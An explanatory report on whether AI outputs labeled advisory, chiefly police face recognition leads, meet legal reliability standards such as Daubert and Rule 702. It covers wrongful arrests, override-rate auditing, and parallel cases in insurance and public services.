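# Reliability standards for AI outputs that are labeled advisory

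## Leads, evidence and the reliability tests courts apply

Police forces, hospitals, insurers and public agencies use AI systems whose results they call leads, suggestions or decision support, leaving the decision to a person. US law requires proof of reliability before a jury hears scientific evidence, and regulators in many countries require it for medical devices and some automated decisions. Those requirements usually don't apply to a result labeled advisory, even when it largely determines what happens to someone. Face recognition in American criminal investigations is a good case for studying this gap, because police have used it since 2001 and American courts have unusually explicit tests for the reliability of expert evidence.

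### From a photograph to an arrest

When a shop camera records a theft by someone no witness knows, a police officer can pick a frame that shows the thief's face and submit it to a face recognition search. This frame is called the probe image. Clare Garvie describes the search in *What Defense Counsel Should Know About Facial Recognition Technology*, published in 2023 by the NACDL, the US association of criminal defense lawyers. The officer may be able to choose among databases of booking photographs, driver's license photographs or, in some systems, pictures collected from the internet. Many systems also let the officer edit the probe image first. The edit is often a crop, but officers have also pasted another person's eyes over a subject's closed ones, and merged blurred pictures of two different people into one face.

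The software converts the face into a mathematical representation called a template and compares it with the templates on file. It returns a candidate list, a ranked set of similar faces that may be empty or run to hundreds, depending on the image and how the agency configured the system. If the database holds no photograph of the thief, every face on the list belongs to someone else. The officer then compares the candidates with the probe image, often with confidence scores and arrest records on the same screen, and decides which, if any, is a likely match.

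The Michigan State Police warn in capitals, at the top of the report sent to the investigator, that the match is "an investigative lead only and is not probable cause to arrest." The New York Police Department's Patrol Guide has a similar rule, which also covers search warrants. Probable cause is the level of justification US law requires for an arrest or a search warrant. The known facts must give a reasonable person grounds to believe that the suspect committed the crime, or that the search will turn up evidence of one. The Supreme Court has declined to define probable cause as a percentage, but it is a much lower standard than proof at trial.

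So the investigator needs something more, and commonly gets it from a photo lineup. *Witness-Washing Facial Recognition Technology* (Rouse, 2025) describes the usual practice. The officer puts the chosen candidate's picture among pictures of people known to be innocent and shows the set to a witness. If the witness picks the candidate, the investigator applies for a warrant, a judge finds probable cause, and police make the arrest.

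The candidate list is an advisory output, meaning a result of an AI system that a person is formally free to accept or reject before anyone acts on it. It is also a lead, which is an advisory output that police use to direct an investigation and do not intend to offer as proof. The decision chain is the whole sequence of human and machine steps from the first output to the action that affects someone. The label "lead only" describes what police may do with the list, but it doesn't indicate how often the list is wrong or prevent the list from influencing later steps. The witness at the lineup, for example, is looking at a face that the software selected because it resembles the thief's.

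Nobody seriously proposes that every lead should meet a courtroom standard. Police follow up anonymous tips, and some departments have listened to psychics, on the understanding that other evidence must support anything they learn. Garvie accepts this in the NACDL guide, but objects that without a baseline estimate of a technique's reliability, an investigator cannot know how much more evidence is needed to reach probable cause. A lead of unknown strength that looks like a technical finding can do more damage than one everyone knows is weak.

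### What courts require of expert evidence

If the prosecutor wanted to show the match itself to a jury, a court would have to decide whether it was admissible, meaning whether it could be presented as evidence at trial. In American courts, an expert witness normally presents scientific comparisons to the jury. The National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025), a handbook for federal judges, traces the tests for such witnesses back to 1923.

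In *Frye v. United States*, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion of a lie detector result because the technique had not gained "general acceptance" among scientists. The *Frye* test requires only that the relevant scientific community generally accept the method. A judge can apply the test by finding out how many scientists in the field accept the method, so it is easy to use, but it is only as good as that community. The Supreme Court later remarked that general acceptance does not help where the discipline itself lacks reliability, and gave astrology as an example. Some states still use *Frye*, though in Illinois, according to *Rule 702 Testimony by Experts*, it applies only to new or novel methods.

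The federal courts moved on in 1993. The plaintiffs in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* blamed an anti-nausea drug for birth defects, and the trial court had rejected their expert under *Frye*. The Supreme Court held that general acceptance was no longer the only test and made the trial judge a gatekeeper, who must personally find the expert's method reliable before the jury hears it. It offered five factors:

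- whether anyone can test the technique, and whether anyone has
- whether other scientists have reviewed it and a journal has published it
- its known or potential error rate
- whether standards control how people carry it out, and whether anyone maintains them
- how widely the relevant scientists accept it

A judge may weigh the Daubert factors as the case requires, or use others. Chief Justice Rehnquist, dissenting in part in Daubert, complained that the Court was asking judges to become "amateur scientists."

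Two later decisions made *Daubert* harder to avoid, and both bear on face matching. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), experts drew a conclusion about the cause of one man's lung cancer from studies that included one on infant mice that developed a different cancer. The Court found too wide an "analytical gap" between the data and the conclusion. Good test results on clear photographs leave the same kind of gap when police run a face recognition algorithm on a dark, retouched still. In 2023 the NACDL guide reported that police were searching with poorer and more heavily edited images than any test had covered. *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) then extended the gatekeeping duty to experts who rely on technical skill or experience. An officer who testified as an expert about matching faces by trained eye could therefore not avoid scrutiny by saying the method was not scientific.

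Federal Rule of Evidence 702 now contains these holdings. It requires a qualified witness and four further showings (U.S. Code, *Rule 702*, 2023), which the table restates in plain words with an example of each.

| What the party offering the expert must show | What that would mean for a face search |
|---|---|
| (a) The expert's knowledge will help the judge or jury | The expert can tell more from the two pictures than jurors could by looking at them |
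| (b) The opinion rests on sufficient facts or data | The probe image holds enough detail of the face for a comparison |
| (c) The opinion is the product of reliable principles and methods | Studies of the search, including the officer's review of the list, show how often it is wrong |
| (d) The opinion reflects a reliable application of those methods to the case | The officer followed the tested procedure on this image, and the expert claims no more than the procedure can support |

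The wording comes from a December 2023 amendment, which made explicit that the party offering the expert must show that each item is more likely than not satisfied. Many judges had been leaving weak data or sloppy application for the jury to weigh, and the committee that drafts the rules called those rulings incorrect. The amendment also tightened item (d) to guard against overstatement. In the accompanying note, the committee advised forensic experts not to claim complete certainty for a subjective method and told judges to obtain an estimate of the error rate where possible. The push for the change came partly from scientists. In *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702*, the committee's reporter recalls that Eric Lander, who co-chaired a White House review of forensic science, asked whether the committee could "change a comma" in the rule as an excuse for a long note on forensic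 reliability. The committee could not do this because notes may only explain real changes to the text.

Even so, Rule 702 is not a severe test in practice. The judge does not have to make a finding unless the other side objects. The party offering the expert has to show only that the opinion is reliable, not that it is correct. After reviewing the case law in 2000, the committee wrote in its notes, reprinted in the U.S. Code, that rejecting expert testimony was the exception. An objection does force the party offering the expert to defend the method, including its error rate if anyone has measured it.

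### Accurate, properly used, admissible

Arguments about face recognition often confuse three separate questions: whether a method is accurate, whether someone used it properly in this case, and whether a court may admit the result as evidence. *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), a report by President Obama's council of science advisers (PCAST), supplied the standard terms for the first two.

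Foundational validity means that suitable studies have shown a method to be repeatable, reproducible and accurate, with known error rates. Temple Law School's *POTUS, PCAST and Forensics* (2016) quotes the requirement that more than one group must have tested the method under conditions appropriate to its intended use. A method is repeatable if the same examiner reaches the same answer on the same samples again, and reproducible if different examiners do. A method can be consistently wrong, so the studies must also measure its error rate, which is the share of cases with a known true answer in which the method gives the wrong one. A face search has two error rates, one for pointing to the wrong person and one for missing the right one, and a single figure for "accuracy" can hide either.

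*On the Continuum of Foundational Validity* (Quigley-McBride and Blackall, 2025) defines foundational validity as sufficient evidence that a method reliably produces "a predictable level of performance." This definition suits leads rather well, because a tool that is often wrong could meet it, provided its users know how often.

What counts as the method matters, because a face search consists of an algorithm and an officer who picks from its list. Researchers have repeatedly measured algorithms and people's skill at matching unfamiliar faces separately, but as of 2023 the NACDL guide had found no comprehensive study of the two working together as they do in an investigation. A vendor's benchmark score therefore supports a claim only about the algorithm.

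Validity as applied means that someone properly used a valid method in the case at hand. Laboratory studies cannot prove this. If an officer pasted a stranger's eyes into the photo used for a face recognition search, the software's test results don't apply to that search, and only a record of the search would reveal the edit.

Admissibility is a legal ruling, and it can differ from both kinds of validity. A *Frye* state may admit a method that has many adherents but no measured error rate, and a court may exclude a well-tested method because the witness is unqualified. Kaminar, writing for a Texas prosecutors' association, objected that PCAST claimed to leave admissibility to the courts while setting its own threshold for it in the form of error rates. The objection is fair about who decides admissibility, since the error rate is one of five factors under *Daubert*, but it doesn't address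 whether the method works. Statisticians use "reliable" to mean consistent, while judges use it to mean trustworthy, and the National Academies handbook lists reliability and validity among the terms that people in this field frequently confuse.

### Tests that apply only at trial

Courts apply *Frye*, *Daubert* and Rule 702 when a party offers a result as evidence and the opponent objects. By then, police have usually already used the lead to show a witness one person's photograph and to jail that person. In several known cases, they jailed the wrong person. A defendant who pleads guilty never reaches an admissibility hearing.

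Even at trial, the face recognition match tends to stay hidden. Rouse calls it "witness-washing" to feed an algorithm's result into a human decision and then disclose only the human part. The prosecution presents a witness who picked the defendant from a lineup, but no expert whose method the defense could challenge. By Rouse's count, appellate courts had examined police face recognition in only three decisions by 2025. None evaluated its reliability, and the court in *Geiger v. State* reasoned that reliability did not matter for a mere lead.

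Federal rulemakers have been working on a related problem, which is that Rule 702 governs experts but an AI result can also reach a jury through a witness with no expertise. In *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026), Judge Jesse Furman, who chairs the drafting committee, explains that Rule 702 does not clearly cover face recognition testimony from a person who merely "pressed the button." The law professor Jeffrey Bellin writes, in an abstract on Legal Theory Blog (*Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, 2026), that no rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the perpetrator. Bellin would treat such statements as hearsay, like the reported words of an absent person. The committee doubts that this fits, because the remedy for hearsay is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine a program.

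The committee's own answer was a draft Rule 707, which would require the four showings of Rule 702 for AI results offered without an expert. The May 2026 version would ordinarily require the party to call an expert, unless it had other proof, such as convincing validation tests. In a draft note, the committee told judges to consider whether anyone had validated the system in circumstances similar enough to the case, which is close to what *Joiner* requires of human experts. The committee then held the draft back for further study. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reported that any version was more than three years from taking effect, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

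The delay changes little for leads. The draft's title limits it to evidence "presented at trial," so adopting it would not change the treatment of a candidate list that only the detective uses.

The same pattern occurs in medicine, insurance and public administration, where software flags a patient, recommends refusing a claim or ranks a benefits file for investigation, and a clinician or an official signs the decision. Formal reliability tests in these fields also tend to apply to particular categories, such as medical devices or automated decisions, and labeling an output advisory can keep it out of those categories.

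## Finding out how much the output really decides

A clinician's or official's signature on a decision shows who had the authority to make it, but not whether that person weighed anything beyond the software's result. Anyone judging a tool labeled advisory should therefore check whether people treat its output as advice in practice before arguing about its accuracy.

### Tracing an output through the decision chain

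An auditor can apply the following steps to one disputed case or to a year of decisions.

1. List every step from the first output to the action, including steps in other agencies. Note who took each step, what that person saw and what they passed on.
2. For each action that affects someone, take the output out of the file and ask whether the remaining material would have justified the action.
3. Measure the override rate, which is the share of outputs that reviewers reject or change, and the time they spend on each one.
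4. List what the reviewer knew that did not come from the tool, and whether the reviewer looked at it before or after seeing the output.
5. Find out what it costs the reviewer to disagree. A reviewer who can accept with one click but must justify a rejection in writing, or explain it to a manager, has a reason to accept.

The second step needs some care because almost every useful lead, even an anonymous tip, changes what happens by pointing police to a suspect they would never have looked at otherwise. If the evidence police gathered afterward could have supported the arrest by itself, the output only directed their attention. Otherwise, the output decided the matter, whatever its label.

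An agency that handles thousands of cases can directly measure how much the output influences decisions by withholding it from reviewers in a random share of cases and comparing their decisions with the rest. Comparing decisions from the year before it adopted the tool with those from the year after is easier but gives weaker evidence, since agencies often change their rules or staffing at the same time.

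### Why a low override rate proves little

Critics of a tool often quote a low override rate as proof that the human review is a sham. It isn't proof, because people should seldom reject the results of an accurate tool. The override rate mixes three quantities:

override rate = (share of outputs that are wrong × share of wrong outputs rejected) + (share of outputs that are right × share of right outputs rejected)

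Very different tools can produce the same total. The table compares two invented ones.

| Per 10,000 outputs | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 1,000 | 100 |
| Wrong outputs that reviewers reject | 150 | 95 |
| Right outputs that reviewers reject | 45 | 100 |
| Total overrides | 195 | 195 |
| Wrong outputs that people act on | 850 | 5 |

Both tools have an override rate of just under 2 percent, but Tool B's reviewers catch nearly every error, while Tool A's let 850 through. A high override rate can also be misleading if reviewers are mostly rejecting correct results.

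An auditor needs to know the tool's error rate and the share of its errors that reviewers catch. The most direct way to measure both is to draw a random sample of accepted and rejected outputs and have people who have not seen the tool's answers work out the right ones. Experiments that add known errors to a reviewer's workload measure the share caught under controlled conditions.

Review time is easier to collect than the other figures, and it is sometimes enough to show how much the output decides. In 2023 the news organization ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim they denied through a system that flagged mismatches between tests and diagnoses. Cigna replied that the system was simple sorting software for routine, inexpensive tests and involved no AI. Either way, nobody can read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds, so the doctors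 were not checking the flag against the file.

### Five arrests that began with a face match

Lawsuits have revealed in unusual detail the decisions that led to several wrongful arrests. Many of the details below are allegations that no court has tested, though the police have conceded the central error in two of the cases.

Garvie, who wrote the defense lawyers' guide, said in a Grid interview, *Can police use facial recognition as probable cause?* (2022), that most if not all of the policies Garvie had read allowed face recognition only for generating leads. But Garvie knew of about half a dozen arrests in which only the search tied the person to the crime.

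**Nijeer Parks** was one of three people Garvie named as misidentified. In 2019 police in Woodbridge, New Jersey, were looking for a shoplifter who had left behind a fake driver's license, and a search on the license photo led to Parks. The detective, who had not witnessed the crime, compared the suspect's picture with Parks's booking photograph and did no other investigation, so everything in the file against Parks came from the match. Parks had been about 30 miles away that day, but nobody established this. Parks spent ten days in jail and considered pleading guilty for fear of a 20-year sentence. Prosecutors dropped the case, and Parks's lawsuit ended in a settlement in 2024.

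Police formally checked the match in **Porcha Woodruff**'s case. Detroit's policy also treated a match as a lead, and in 2023 detectives investigating a carjacking followed up a match with a photo lineup, from which the victim picked Woodruff. But the search had put her picture in the lineup, so the victim's choice was not independent of it. Officers arrested Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, and prosecutors dropped the charges within weeks. In her lawsuit, filed that August, she objected that nobody had described the robber as pregnant. Detroit's police chief blamed poor investigative work and defended the technology.

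Angela Lipps, a Tennessee grandmother, spent more than five months in custody over bank frauds in Fargo, North Dakota, a state she had never visited. An investigator with the police in neighboring West Fargo, who were working on a similar case, ran a face search on the photo from a suspect's fake ID, and the software returned a picture of Lipps from social media. *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (MPR News, 2026) reports that Fargo detectives wrongly assumed West Fargo had also searched with the surveillance photos. A person who carries a fake ID may not be the person pictured on it, so even a correct match would have identified the person in the ID photo without showing who was in the bank.

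West Fargo's detectives told MPR News that they did not have enough evidence to charge anyone in their own case. In Fargo, a detective named Lucas Heck requested a warrant based on the same match. The county prosecutor's office filed for it, a judge found probable cause, and US marshals arrested Lipps at gunpoint in July 2025. Three people had nominally reviewed the lead, but according to the complaint, as described in TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026), Heck did not disclose that the match came from the ID photo or that such results are only leads. If that is right, the prosecutor and the judge could not have made up for what the detective had missed.

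Lipps also alleges that Fargo had no policy, training or oversight for face recognition at the time. She alleges that police overlooked, among other things, differences in build, facial features and tattoos between her and the woman on the surveillance video (ABC News, *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match*, 2026). Her lawyers told the radio station KFGO that they had found no sign that anyone checked whether she was in North Dakota when the thefts took place (*Fargo Police Chief Dave Zibolski gives update on Angela Lipps investigation*, 2026). The bank records that led to her release on Christmas Eve would have shown whether she was there.

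The match accounts for only part of the time Lipps spent in jail. ABC News, citing the complaint, reported that officials in Tennessee held Lipps for several months while they resolved alleged probation violations from earlier, unrelated matters. The legal website FindLaw attributes the delay to Lipps contesting her extradition. Either way, other officials and procedures lengthened the detention, so an account of the tool's influence has to separate the warrant, which depended on the match, from the months that followed.

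Fargo's police chief, Dave Zibolski, at first defended the investigation. Asked about an apology, he said the department did not yet know what involvement, if any, Lipps had, according to WDAY Radio's *Chief Zibolski believes no mistakes were made in the Angela Lipps investigation*. On March 24, 2026, after learning which image West Fargo had used, he acknowledged that the department had overlooked steps and apologized to the public, though not to Lipps. Lipps sued the city and Heck in September for $10 million. Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026) reported on December 2 that Fargo denies all the allegations and has asked the court to dismiss the case with prejudice, which would bar Lipps from filing it again.

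Robert Dillon lives in Florida, more than 300 miles from the Jacksonville Beach restaurant where a man had tried to lure a child. Police there had surveillance images that Dillon's lawsuit calls "poor quality," and a search of them allegedly reported Dillon as "a 93% match," according to ABC News' *Man sues law enforcement* (2026). A score like this is the software's measure of how similar two pictures are. It doesn't mean there is a 93 percent chance that they show the same man, because it doesn't account for how many other people look similar.

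Dillon told the officers that he had never been to Jacksonville Beach. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026) describes the match as the key evidence against this alibi. In a sound investigation, the police would have used the alibi to test the match. (CBS calls him Richard and dates the arrest to 2023, while ABC calls him Robert and dates it to 2024.) Prosecutors dropped the case within weeks. Dillon and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued in June 2026. The defendants include the Jacksonville Beach police and the Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, which runs the face recognition system for agencies across Florida.

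The sheriff's office has defended itself by pointing to the advisory label. It told ABC News that its training treats the system as "an investigative tool only," that results "are never 'matches,'" and that liability rests solely with any officer who made an arrest on the result alone. This defense is coherent and may win, but it means that the agency running the search relied on officers in other departments not to arrest on a result alone. Dillon's lawyers argue that neither agency did enough to prevent such arrests.

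Jason Killinger was arrested after face recognition at the Peppermill casino in Reno, Nevada, flagged him in September 2023 as a man the casino had banned for falling asleep there. The software reportedly rated the match 100 percent certain. Reno's police had no policy on face recognition, according to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*, and the arresting officer, Richard Jager, testified that the custom was to accept matches from reputable businesses.

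The officer, Jager, had good information beyond the output. Killinger was carrying several forms of identification in his own name, including a photo driver's license that met federal security standards. Jager called a sergeant about the contradiction, and the sergeant told him to make the arrest and use fingerprints to settle the question. Jager also suggested that Killinger might have an accomplice at the motor vehicle department. Jager treated the match as fixed and looked for a way to explain away the license, so an auditor who recorded only that he had checked the suspect's ID would have wrongly marked this step as a safeguard.

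Jager testified in January 2026 that the arrest should never have happened, because the match needed corroboration and had none. The casino has settled with Killinger. In March a federal judge allowed Killinger to add the city as a defendant over its training. *Civil liberties groups join lawsuit over Reno PD reliance on third-party LFR* (Burt, 2026) reported that the ACLU and the Innocence Project had taken up the case. By October the city's liability depended on its training, according to *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training* (Burt, 2026). The complaint alleges thousands of similar arrests, a number that no court has tested. In another suit, a federal judge in Kentucky let Alain Vizcay Osorio's false-arrest claim proceed in November, according to *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (ID Tech, 2026).

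In the five cases, the evidence that would have cleared the suspect was often easy to get. Bank records, a license or a call about an alibi would have raised serious doubt within a day or so. The labels and policies, where they existed, called for further investigation but evidently did not lead officers to look for evidence that the match was wrong.

### How many such arrests there have been

The number of known cases is small and has grown slowly. Garvie reported three misidentified people in 2022, and by May 2023 there were five, all of them Black men. In early 2025 the *Washington Post* counted at least eight wrongful arrests. By 2026 Biometric Update called Killinger's arrest "at least the twelfth," FindLaw put the total at a dozen or more, and CBS News wrote of "over a dozen." None of these last three outlets explains how it counted, so they may all be repeating the same list.

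The *Post* also examined 23 police departments that had detailed records of face recognition use, and found that 15 had arrested people without any independent evidence connecting them to the crime. Many of those people may have been guilty, but this figure is more useful to an auditor than a count of known mistakes because it shows how many departments ignored the advisory label. Departments with detailed records may not be typical, though.

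Counts of wrongful arrests are minimums. To be counted, a person usually has to learn of a search that police rarely disclose, prove their innocence, and find a lawyer or a reporter. Courts may also order agencies to erase the record once a person is cleared, which can hide the case. Payne (2026), in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*, describes another man whom Jacksonville officers wrongly arrested. Payne calls him only "Nick," and a judge had ordered his case expunged.

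The number of searches that went right is even harder to find. In the Grid interview, Garvie guessed at 100,000 cases since 2001, "maybe more." Dividing a dozen errors by 100,000 gives a rate of about 1 in 8,000, which is worthless because the dozen leaves out mistakes nobody discovered and the 100,000 is a guess that includes searches that led to no arrest. An agency can't count convictions as successes either, because innocent people sometimes plead guilty, as Parks considered doing. When a search points to the wrong person and the detective drops the lead, there may be no record of the error.

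The Fargo case suggests that much goes unrecorded. After the department ran all the surveillance photos through the proper channel, Zibolski said that "other folks" had come to its attention, according to KVRR's *Fargo Police admit errors in Angela Lipps investigation, implement new AI policy*. Without a record of what happened to each person, nobody can tell whether the new searches worked better than the old one.

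The Fargo Police Department's policy *Facial Recognition Technology Use* (2026) took effect the day after the chief's apology. Officers must record how many leads each search produced and what other means they used to confirm an identity. The commander of criminal investigations should review all uses and the case outcomes every month. If the department keeps those records, an auditor could carry out most of the five tracing steps from the files.

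### The same dispute in insurance and public services

UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, has defended a tool called nH Predict in much the same terms as the Pinellas sheriff. It compares a patient with earlier ones to estimate how long they will need rehabilitation after leaving hospital. In November 2023 the families of two patients who had died sued the company in Minnesota. They allege that it used the estimates in place of doctors' judgment to cut off care that Medicare, the public insurance program for older Americans, should have covered.

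UnitedHealth says that nH Predict is a guide that helps staff tell families and care providers what help a patient may need. It says its medical directors make the coverage decisions, using Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan. But in 2023 the health news site STAT reported that managers had told employees to keep patients' stays within 1 percent of the length the algorithm predicted. This matters for the fifth tracing step because, if employees are judged on staying near the estimate, they have a strong reason not to depart from it, even though they are formally free to do so.

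The success rate of appeals doesn't establish the families' further claim that nH Predict is wrong 90 percent of the time. Patients who appealed won about nine cases out of ten, but by the families' own account only about 0.2 percent of patients appeal, and those with strong cases are presumably more likely to try. An appeal can also succeed because a doctor has sent in new records. The lack of appeals from the other 99.8 percent doesn't show that the denials were right either, since many of these patients were old, ill and short of time. A random sample of denials, reviewed by doctors who had not seen the estimate, would give a usable error rate.

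In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let the families continue with their claims for breach of contract and bad faith. Those claims rest on a promise in the company's plan documents that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. Whether the estimates served only as a guide is therefore a factual question for the court, which will need to know what the doctors did with each one.

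Public agencies have sometimes published override rates, which private companies keep to themselves. Spain's police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a man reported for attacking his partner or former partner will attack her again. An officer answers questions, the software assigns a risk level, and that level determines how much protection the police offer the woman. Officers may raise the level if they think it is too low, but the *New York Times* reported in 2024 that they accept the software's rating about 95 percent of the time.

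The newspaper also cited a review of 98 women who had been killed. VioGén had rated 55 of them at negligible or low risk. These deaths are a strong reason to examine the system, but they don't give its error rate. If most women who report violence receive a low rating, a fair number of the killings will be in that group even when the ratings are sensible. An auditor would need the number of women at each risk level and the rate of later attacks among them. Those rates would also need adjusting, because police protection prevents some attacks on the women with high ratings.

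Poland's employment offices had a far lower override rate. From 2014 they used a computer-scored interview to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help each person could get. Clerks could change the result, but *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (Niklas, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Szymielewicz, 2015), a study for the Polish digital rights group Panoptykon Foundation, reported that they did so in 0.58 percent of cases. Niklas later attributed this to lack of time, fear of repercussions from supervisors and a belief that the computer was objective. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the scheme's legal basis in 2018, and the government abandoned it the following year.

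Nobody can calculate what share of the software's errors the Polish clerks caught, because a person has no true profile to check the assigned one against, whereas a face match is either right or wrong. The agency could still have measured the software's influence by asking some clerks to assign profiles without seeing its result. Suppose those clerks had chosen a different profile from the software's for 20 percent of people, while clerks who saw the result changed only 0.58 percent. The software would then have changed the decision in roughly 19 of every 100 cases.

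## The checks a criminal lead meets before trial

In an American criminal case, several people besides the detective can question a lead, but almost none of them has a duty to ask how often the tool that produced the lead is wrong. A judge signs the warrant, a grand jury approves the charge, another judge sets bail, and two lawyers negotiate a plea.

Much of the reason is Rule 1101(d) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which exempts grand juries, the issuing of warrants, preliminary hearings, bail and sentencing from all of those rules except the ones that protect confidences, such as conversations between lawyer and client. Rule 702 therefore doesn't apply in these proceedings, and neither do the Daubert factors. Many states have a similar provision. One practical argument for the exemption is that police may need a warrant within hours, before anyone could assemble experts for a hearing.

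| Stage | Who decides | Does anyone have to ask whether the tool is reliable? |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation | Police | Not unless a local law or the department's policy requires it |
| Warrant | A judge, hearing only from the police or prosecutor | Only as part of judging probable cause |
| First hearing after an arrest without a warrant | A judge | Only as part of judging probable cause |
| Grand jury | Citizens, hearing only the prosecutor's case | No |
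| Bail | A judge | No |
| Guilty plea | The defendant, with a judge's approval | No, though a federal judge must find some factual basis for the plea |
| Trial | A judge on admissibility, then usually a jury | Yes, if the prosecution offers the result through an expert and the defense objects |
| Sentencing | A judge | Only in general terms |

### Investigations and warrants

During the investigation, the only limits on a lead usually come from the police department. The Kentucky League of Cities' model policy for police (2025) is typical. Like the Michigan and New York rules, it treats a match as less than probable cause. Officers can follow that rule without asking how reliable the search is.

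In *The Face of Criminality*, Jones (2026) argues for a warrant requirement specific to face recognition. This would involve a judge earlier, but the judge would mainly decide whether the police have good enough grounds to run the search, not whether the software works.

The application for an arrest or search warrant is a better place to raise reliability. In *Illinois v. Gates* (1983), the Supreme Court told judges to consider all the circumstances when police rely on an informant, including whether the informant is truthful and how they know what they claim. The Court later took a similarly flexible approach to drug-sniffing dogs in *Florida v. Harris*. A judge can ask equivalent questions about an algorithm, but the suspect isn't there to raise them, and the judge normally knows only what the officer has written down.

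The judge may not spend long on it, either. *Unwarranted Warrants* (De Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley, 2025) analyzed more than 33,000 reviews from Utah's electronic warrant system. Judges approved 98 percent of the applications, and the median review took three minutes. A high approval rate, like a low override rate, is weak evidence of careless review by itself, because most of what was submitted may have been sound. The short review time is stronger evidence. A judge could read a short application in three minutes but would be unlikely to ask how a face search works, especially if the officer hadn't mentioned one.

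Police do not always tell judges how they identified a suspect. In *State v. Tolbert*, a murder case in Cleveland, police applied for a warrant to search a suspect's home without disclosing that they were relying on face recognition, according to the ACLU of Ohio. Clearview AI, which supplied the face recognition search, includes a disclaimer about reliability with its results, and the judge did not learn of that either. The trial judge suppressed the evidence police found in the house, which barred the prosecution from using it, and prosecutors appealed. In a brief supporting the trial judge, the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL) argued that the detective had made false statements intentionally or recklessly.

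Robert Dillon, the Florida man whose face search produced a "93% match," asked the court on November 30 for permission to amend his complaint (Torpey, 2026, *A 93% AI Facial Recognition Match Helped Get Him Arrested*). He alleges that police had contradictory face recognition results and that a search of license plate readers had found no trace of his vehicles, but that the judge who signed the warrant saw neither the results nor the plate search. The plate search is weak evidence for him, since he could have traveled in someone else's car. The contradictory face results are more serious because they bear directly on the match that the police did report.

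A defendant can challenge a misleading warrant application under *Franks v. Delaware* (1978). If the officer lied or showed reckless disregard for the truth, the court removes the false statements and decides whether the rest would have justified the warrant. Lower courts treat omissions similarly, by adding the missing facts. The test resembles the second tracing step above, which removes the output from the file to see what remains. But a *Franks* challenge comes after the search or arrest, and the defendant must first find out that there was a face match.

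Lead-only policies may make it harder for a judge to review the lead. An officer who knows that a match cannot establish probable cause has an innocent reason to leave it out of the warrant application and describe only the evidence that followed. The judge then sees, for example, a witness's identification but not the search that led to it.

### The first hearing, the grand jury and bail

When police arrest someone without a warrant, a judge must decide whether the police had probable cause, normally within 48 hours. The judge may rely on written statements alone, and a police report often supplies most of the facts. Ferguson (2025) writes in *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports* that the report also shapes later stages of the case, including pretrial detention, plea bargains and trial strategy.

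Some officers now use language models to draft those reports from recorded audio. *Judge releases DUI suspect after reading AI-assisted police report disclosure* (Henderson, 2026) describes a November 2026 case in which an Arizona judge found no probable cause and released a man arrested for drunk driving after learning that the officer had used an AI tool to write the arrest report. Unlike a face search, a report-writing tool is supposed to record what the officer saw, not find a suspect. Still, the case shows that a judge at this early stage can refuse to take an AI tool's work on trust. The judge could do this only because someone had disclosed that the tool was used.

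For serious charges, the federal system and many states then use a grand jury, a group of citizens who hear the prosecutor's evidence in secret and decide whether to issue an indictment, or formal charge. The defense has no right to take part. The Supreme Court held in *Costello v. United States* (1956) that an indictment can stand even if the grand jury heard only hearsay, and in *United States v. Williams* (1992) that federal prosecutors do not have to present evidence favorable to the suspect. The jurors may therefore hear a detective testify that the police identified the suspect but never learn how.

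At a bail hearing, the judge mostly decides whether the defendant will come back to court and whether release would endanger anyone. Federal bail law expressly sets aside the trial rules on admissibility. The judge may receive a second advisory output, a risk score. The widely used Public Safety Assessment, for instance, calculates scores from nine facts about a person's age and record, and judges may depart from the recommendation that accompanies them. Researchers have studied how well such scores predict, but a judge doesn't have to hold a reliability hearing before using one.

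Bail affects what happens to a weak lead because people in jail are more likely to plead guilty. *The Downstream Consequences of Misdemeanor Pretrial Detention* (Heaton, Mayson and Stevenson, 2017) found that jailed misdemeanor defendants in Harris County, Texas, were 25 percent more likely to plead guilty than similar defendants who were released. A mistaken match is therefore less likely to be tested if it keeps someone in jail for a few weeks.

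### *Osorio v. Kilmer*

A federal judge in Kentucky has considered a case in which neither a warrant nor an indictment stopped a mistaken face match. In August 2024 a man tried to cash a bad check at a bank in Florence, Kentucky. Detective Ryan Kilmer ran a frame from the bank's camera through face recognition software. According to *Federal Judge Rules Detective Can Be Sued for Jailing Man* (Uniting Now, 2026), a newsletter's summary of the case, the software returned an old booking photograph of Alain Vizcay Osorio, who lived in Nebraska, and a Facebook profile with another man's name.

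Osorio alleges that Kilmer settled on him without further investigation. Kilmer allegedly wrote in his warrant application that he had identified the suspect with "investigatory tools," without mentioning the software. Police arrested Osorio in Florida and sent him to Kentucky, where a grand jury indicted him for forgery. He spent more than two weeks in jail. Prosecutors dropped the case after he showed that he was at work in Nebraska when the man walked into the bank.

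Press accounts differ on some dates. Uniting Now dates the arrest to January 9, 2025, the release on bond to January 24 and the dismissal to May 7. ID Tech, relaying a Reuters report, places the arrest in 2024, possibly through confusion with the date of the attempted fraud. It also dates the ruling to a Friday, apparently November 6, 2026, while Uniting Now dates it to Monday, November 9.

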